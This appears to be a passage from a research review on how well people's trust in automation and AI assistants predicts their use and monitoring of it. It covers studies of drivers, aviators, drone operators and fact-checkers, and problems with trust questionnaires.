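Suppose the correlation between trust and use is 0.15 between people and 1 between plants, so the plants that operators trust most are also the ones they use most. If differences between plants account for 20% of the variation in both trust and use, the pooled correlation is 0.32. It rises to 0.58 if they account for half the variation, and to 0.83 if they account for 80%. A researcher could therefore find a high correlation by including some very bad pumps, even though trust would barely predict which operators use a given pump most.

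In Jieun Lee's repeats, differences between plants hardly affected how much people used automatic mode, so pooling could do little to raise the correlation.

### Do people watch trusted automation less?

People probably watch a machine somewhat less when they think it performs well, but the evidence is limited. Patton found an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and monitoring, twice as strong as the link between trust and use, and suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust. That average is based on only three correlations, two from the same 35 drivers and one from six of Muir and Moray's operators.

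Patton left out an experiment with 45 people in which monitoring meant asking for more information before deciding whether to accept the automation's suggestion. In that experiment, people with more trust asked for more information (0.35). Patton's reason for leaving it out was that opening and reading extra information takes much more effort than a glance. The distinction is reasonable, but including the experiment weakens the average to −0.14.

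Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*, combined three experiments by researchers at NASA and Old Dominion University. Participants gave separate ratings for performance, process and purpose, the bases of trust that Lee and Moray had named. People who gave higher ratings for performance looked less often at a task that the automation was monitoring for them. Ratings for process and purpose were not linked to how often people looked. This fits the idea that people check a machine to find out whether it is working, and check less when they already expect that it is.

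*Gaze transition entropy and automation trust in a multitasking workspace* (Yamani, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) examined the order of people's glances. People's eyes moved between displays more randomly when they trusted the automation's performance more. Perhaps people who don't need to keep checking one display have no reason to follow a fixed pattern. The study reanalysed earlier data from Sato's group, so it is not independent support for the meta-analysis.

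Sato, Chancey and Yamani (2025), in *Automation to Autonomy*, followed 75 people over three sessions. Participants kept a moving target centred while monitoring another task with help from a signalling system that was right 70% of the time. Over time, their trust in the system's performance rose and they looked at the monitoring task less. Growing trust could explain why they looked less, but so could practice, since people who learn a display can take in more from each glance.

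Patton describes an experiment by Karpinsky and colleagues in which people under heavier workload trusted the automation less and looked less at the task it was helping with. They were presumably too busy to check a machine they doubted. Balfe and colleagues found no difference in trust between signallers who monitored a lot and those who monitored little.

Driving studies give mixed results too. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, put 40 people in a simulated self-driving car and let them watch videos on a tablet. During each 15-minute drive, the researchers asked them eight times how much they trusted the car. The first drive was in sunshine. In the second, it rained heavily, the car sometimes swerved slightly, and the drivers believed half their payment depended on their driving.

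| Average per drive | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Times the driver took over | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Share of looking time spent on the video | 42% | 27% |

Trust, use and monitoring all changed in the expected directions. But the swerves were evidence that the car was driving less well, so they gave drivers a direct reason to watch the road, whatever they thought of the car in general. The comparison also uses averages, so it does not show that the drivers who lost the most trust were the ones who took over most.

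On a third drive, the car swerved hard into the next lane. Drivers trusted it less and watched the road more. When the car behaved normally again, they soon went back to the video and watched the road about as little as before, although their trust took longer to recover.

What people look at also matters. *Investigating shifts in driver attention and trust* (2025) reports that drivers with more trust looked at displays inside the car longer and more often. Some of those displays may show what the automation is doing, but a driver looking at a tablet is watching neither the automation nor the road.

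Some cars now require drivers to watch the road. Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, had 45 people drive a simulated city route five times. The car warned them if they looked away from the road for more than five seconds, so how much they watched did not depend only on trust. For some participants, the car also reached limits at which it prompted them to take over, and these limits kept trust closer to what the car could do and helped sustain monitoring. Even with the warnings about looking away, an alarming number of drivers responded badly when the car failed without notice.

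### Aviators and drone operators

Among the 17 military aviators described at the start of this report, trust ratings did not predict how much they used automation. Each aviator completed four five-minute trials, doing four tasks at once with automation available for each. Ranes and colleagues set the automation's reliability at 70% in two trials and 90% in the other two. The aviators used it about equally at both levels.

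The task made a much greater difference. Each of the 17 aviators flew four trials, which gave 68 chances to hand over each task. The table shows how many times they switched on the automation unprompted for each one.

| Task | Handed over | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Managing resources | 59 of 68 | 87% |
| Tracking a target | 51 of 68 | 75% |
| Communications | 25 of 68 | 37% |
| Monitoring systems | 24 of 68 | 35% |

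The aviators handed over the tasks that needed continuous attention and kept the ones that needed only an occasional response. Their trust ratings could not predict which tasks they would hand over, because each aviator gave one set of answers per trial for all four tasks. An aviator who trusted the automation with the target but not with the radio could not record the difference.

Workload ratings on a sliding scale averaged 20.8 when aviators accepted a prompt to switch the automation on and 15.9 when they did not. Using the automation improved their scores but did not make the work feel easier, possibly because they kept checking it.

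Ranes and colleagues call the result a "belief-behavior gap", but a study of 17 people could easily miss a correlation as small as Patton's average of 0.15. With that sample size, a between-person correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant.

Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, separated trust from behaviour more clearly. Their 68 participants monitored drones with an aid that warned of collisions. One version of the aid tended to miss real dangers, and the other tended to give false alarms. Researchers who study alarms call acting on an alarm "compliance" and taking no action when the alarm is silent "reliance". This sense of "reliance" is narrower than the one used elsewhere in this report.

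Misses and false alarms lowered trust by similar amounts but had opposite effects on behaviour. People complied more with the aid that missed dangers, and relied more on the silence of the aid that gave false alarms.

An invented example shows why this is sensible. Suppose drones meet 100 times and are on a collision course in 50 of those encounters. Two aids each make 20 errors. The first aid's errors are all misses. It sounds 30 alarms, all of them real, but the drones are about to collide in 20 of the 70 encounters when it stays silent. The second aid's errors are all false alarms. It sounds 70 alarms, of which 50 are real, and the drones are always safe when it stays silent. Both aids are right 80% of the time and might deserve the same trust overall, but an operator should treat their alarms and silences quite differently.

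Yamani (2025) notes in *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* that earlier experiments in this line of research had unrealistically high error rates of about 30%. A real aid would probably make far fewer errors, giving operators less chance to learn which kind to expect, so their behaviour might follow their general opinion of the aid more closely.

### AI assistants

People usually decide separately whether to accept each piece of advice from an AI assistant. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, describes trust as a broad impression of a system and reliance as a case-by-case judgement. A trust rating might therefore predict how much advice someone accepts but not which advice.

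In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people checked factual claims with help from an AI. Trust in the AI had a correlation of 0.425 with agreeing with its advice, so it explained about 18% of the variation in agreement. This is much higher than Patton's average. But the correlation was negative within each of the three conditions, which differed in how the AI explained itself (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35).

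Such a reversal is possible if people in some conditions both trusted the AI more and agreed with it more. But if the type of explanation accounted for equal shares of the variation in trust and agreement, each share would have to be at least 55%, according to the formula for pooled correlations with conditions in place of plants. That would be an extraordinarily large effect for a change of explanation. A reversed scale in one of the analyses seems more likely, and until someone resolves the conflict, the 0.425 is weak evidence.

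*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the same figures, so it does not add a second result. It calls the ratings "subjective reliance" instead of trust.

The fact-checking experiment also shows why low trust need not lead to rejection. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." If the evidence supports the AI's claims, a sceptic who checks them will agree with the AI as often as someone who accepts them without checking. Distrust should therefore reduce agreement mainly when checking is too slow or difficult.

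*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured whether people changed their minds. Participants said whether they approved of an expert's view, talked to an AI, and then decided again. Depending on the condition, 38% to 44% moved from approval to rejection. Of the kinds of trust the researchers measured, only trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance on it. After adjusting for initial opinions, people whose trust in its competence was one standard deviation higher relied on the AI about a fifth of a standard deviation more. This fits Muir's expectation that competence would matter most, but the p-value of 0.04 is not strong evidence when researchers test several kinds of trust at once.

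*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports the largest gap between opinion and behaviour. In its first experiment, participants received feedback on an unhelpful assistant and rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. They still followed its advice on 61% of the final trials, although their low opinion of it gave them good reason to follow it less. Some of that agreement may be coincidence, because people sometimes reach the assistant's answer on their own.

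In the second experiment, participants got no feedback and relied on good and bad assistants to the same extent, even though they correctly estimated that the helpful assistant had made fewer false statements than the others. Across the experiments, ratings mostly followed reliance, so these results are exceptions to a general link.

### Problems with the ratings

A weak correlation can also come from poor measurement. If people's answers vary randomly from day to day, the observed correlation will be lower than the real one. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where reliability is the share of a measure's variation that is not random error. If trust and use both have a reliability of 0.7, an observed correlation of 0.15 implies a real one of 0.21. If both reliabilities are only 0.5, it implies 0.30.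 Random error could therefore hide a moderate link but is unlikely to hide a strong one.

The aviators answered the 12 items of the most popular trust questionnaire, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000, after each trial. In *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found that the original version is skewed towards positive ratings. Adding five points to everyone's score would leave a correlation unchanged, but the skew is a problem when it pushes many people close to the top of the scale, where their scores no longer show who trusts the machine more.

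Researchers also often change the questionnaires. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns that altering parts of a validated questionnaire can easily make it invalid. One researcher may drop the items about distrust, while another rewrites them for a particular machine. Each study's correlation can still be sound, but an average across studies then combines correlations for somewhat different attitudes.

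Another problem is that the signallers and the aviators, like Muir and Moray's operators, rated their trust after the behaviour it was supposed to predict.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) has a better design. Its first experiment tests whether people's reported trust after one problem is associated with their willingness to accept an AI's advice on the next. It counts only cases where a person's first answer differs from the AI's, which excludes coincidental agreement. The paper notes that people's general tendency to trust did not predict their reliance in earlier studies, and hypothesizes that trust at a particular moment will predict it better.

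Habit would still have an effect even if the timing were better. Patton reports that people who can choose between several levels of automation tend to pick one and keep it. Harris and colleagues found that participants they had trained for seven hours switched more often than newcomers, perhaps because switching had become easier for them. Someone who never reconsiders a choice may have trusted the machine when she made it, but her trust rating an hour later will do little to predict what she does next.

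### When trust should predict use best

Defenders of trust as a predictor can argue that many of these studies tested it in unsuitable conditions. Chancey and Handley, in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, propose that reliability affects people's use of a machine through their trust only if they face a salient choice and run some risk by depending on it. An operator will use a controller whether or not she trusts it if she has to, or if manual control is too difficult to be a real alternative. Someone with nothing to lose may try a machine out of curiosity even if she distrusts it.

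Chien and colleagues' results fit this account fairly well, if people had more to decide for themselves when the automation did less of the work. The signallers' results also fit, because the signallers could overrule their system at any moment, knew how to do its job and rated that particular system.

Patton cites several studies in which trust mediated the effect of reliability on use, meaning that reliability explained less of the difference in use once the analysis accounted for trust ratings. We would expect this if reliability raises trust and trust then leads to use. But like Muir and Moray, the experimenters did not vary trust separately from reliability, so the effort that a reliable machine saves may explain both the high ratings and the use.

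Free choice and feasible manual control are not enough to make trust predict use. Lee and Moray's operators had both, yet their trust correlated slightly negatively with use. However, they rated the performance of the whole plant while choosing a mode separately for each pump and the heater. The aviators could also choose freely, and they too rated the automation as a whole. More specific ratings are therefore the most promising improvement.

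They would be easy to test with the aviators' simulator. Before each trial, the researchers could ask each aviator how far he trusts the automation with each of the four tasks, and then see whether he hands over the ones he trusts it with most. They would also need to ask how much help he wants with each task. Otherwise, they might mistake a wish to hand over a tedious job for trust in the machine.
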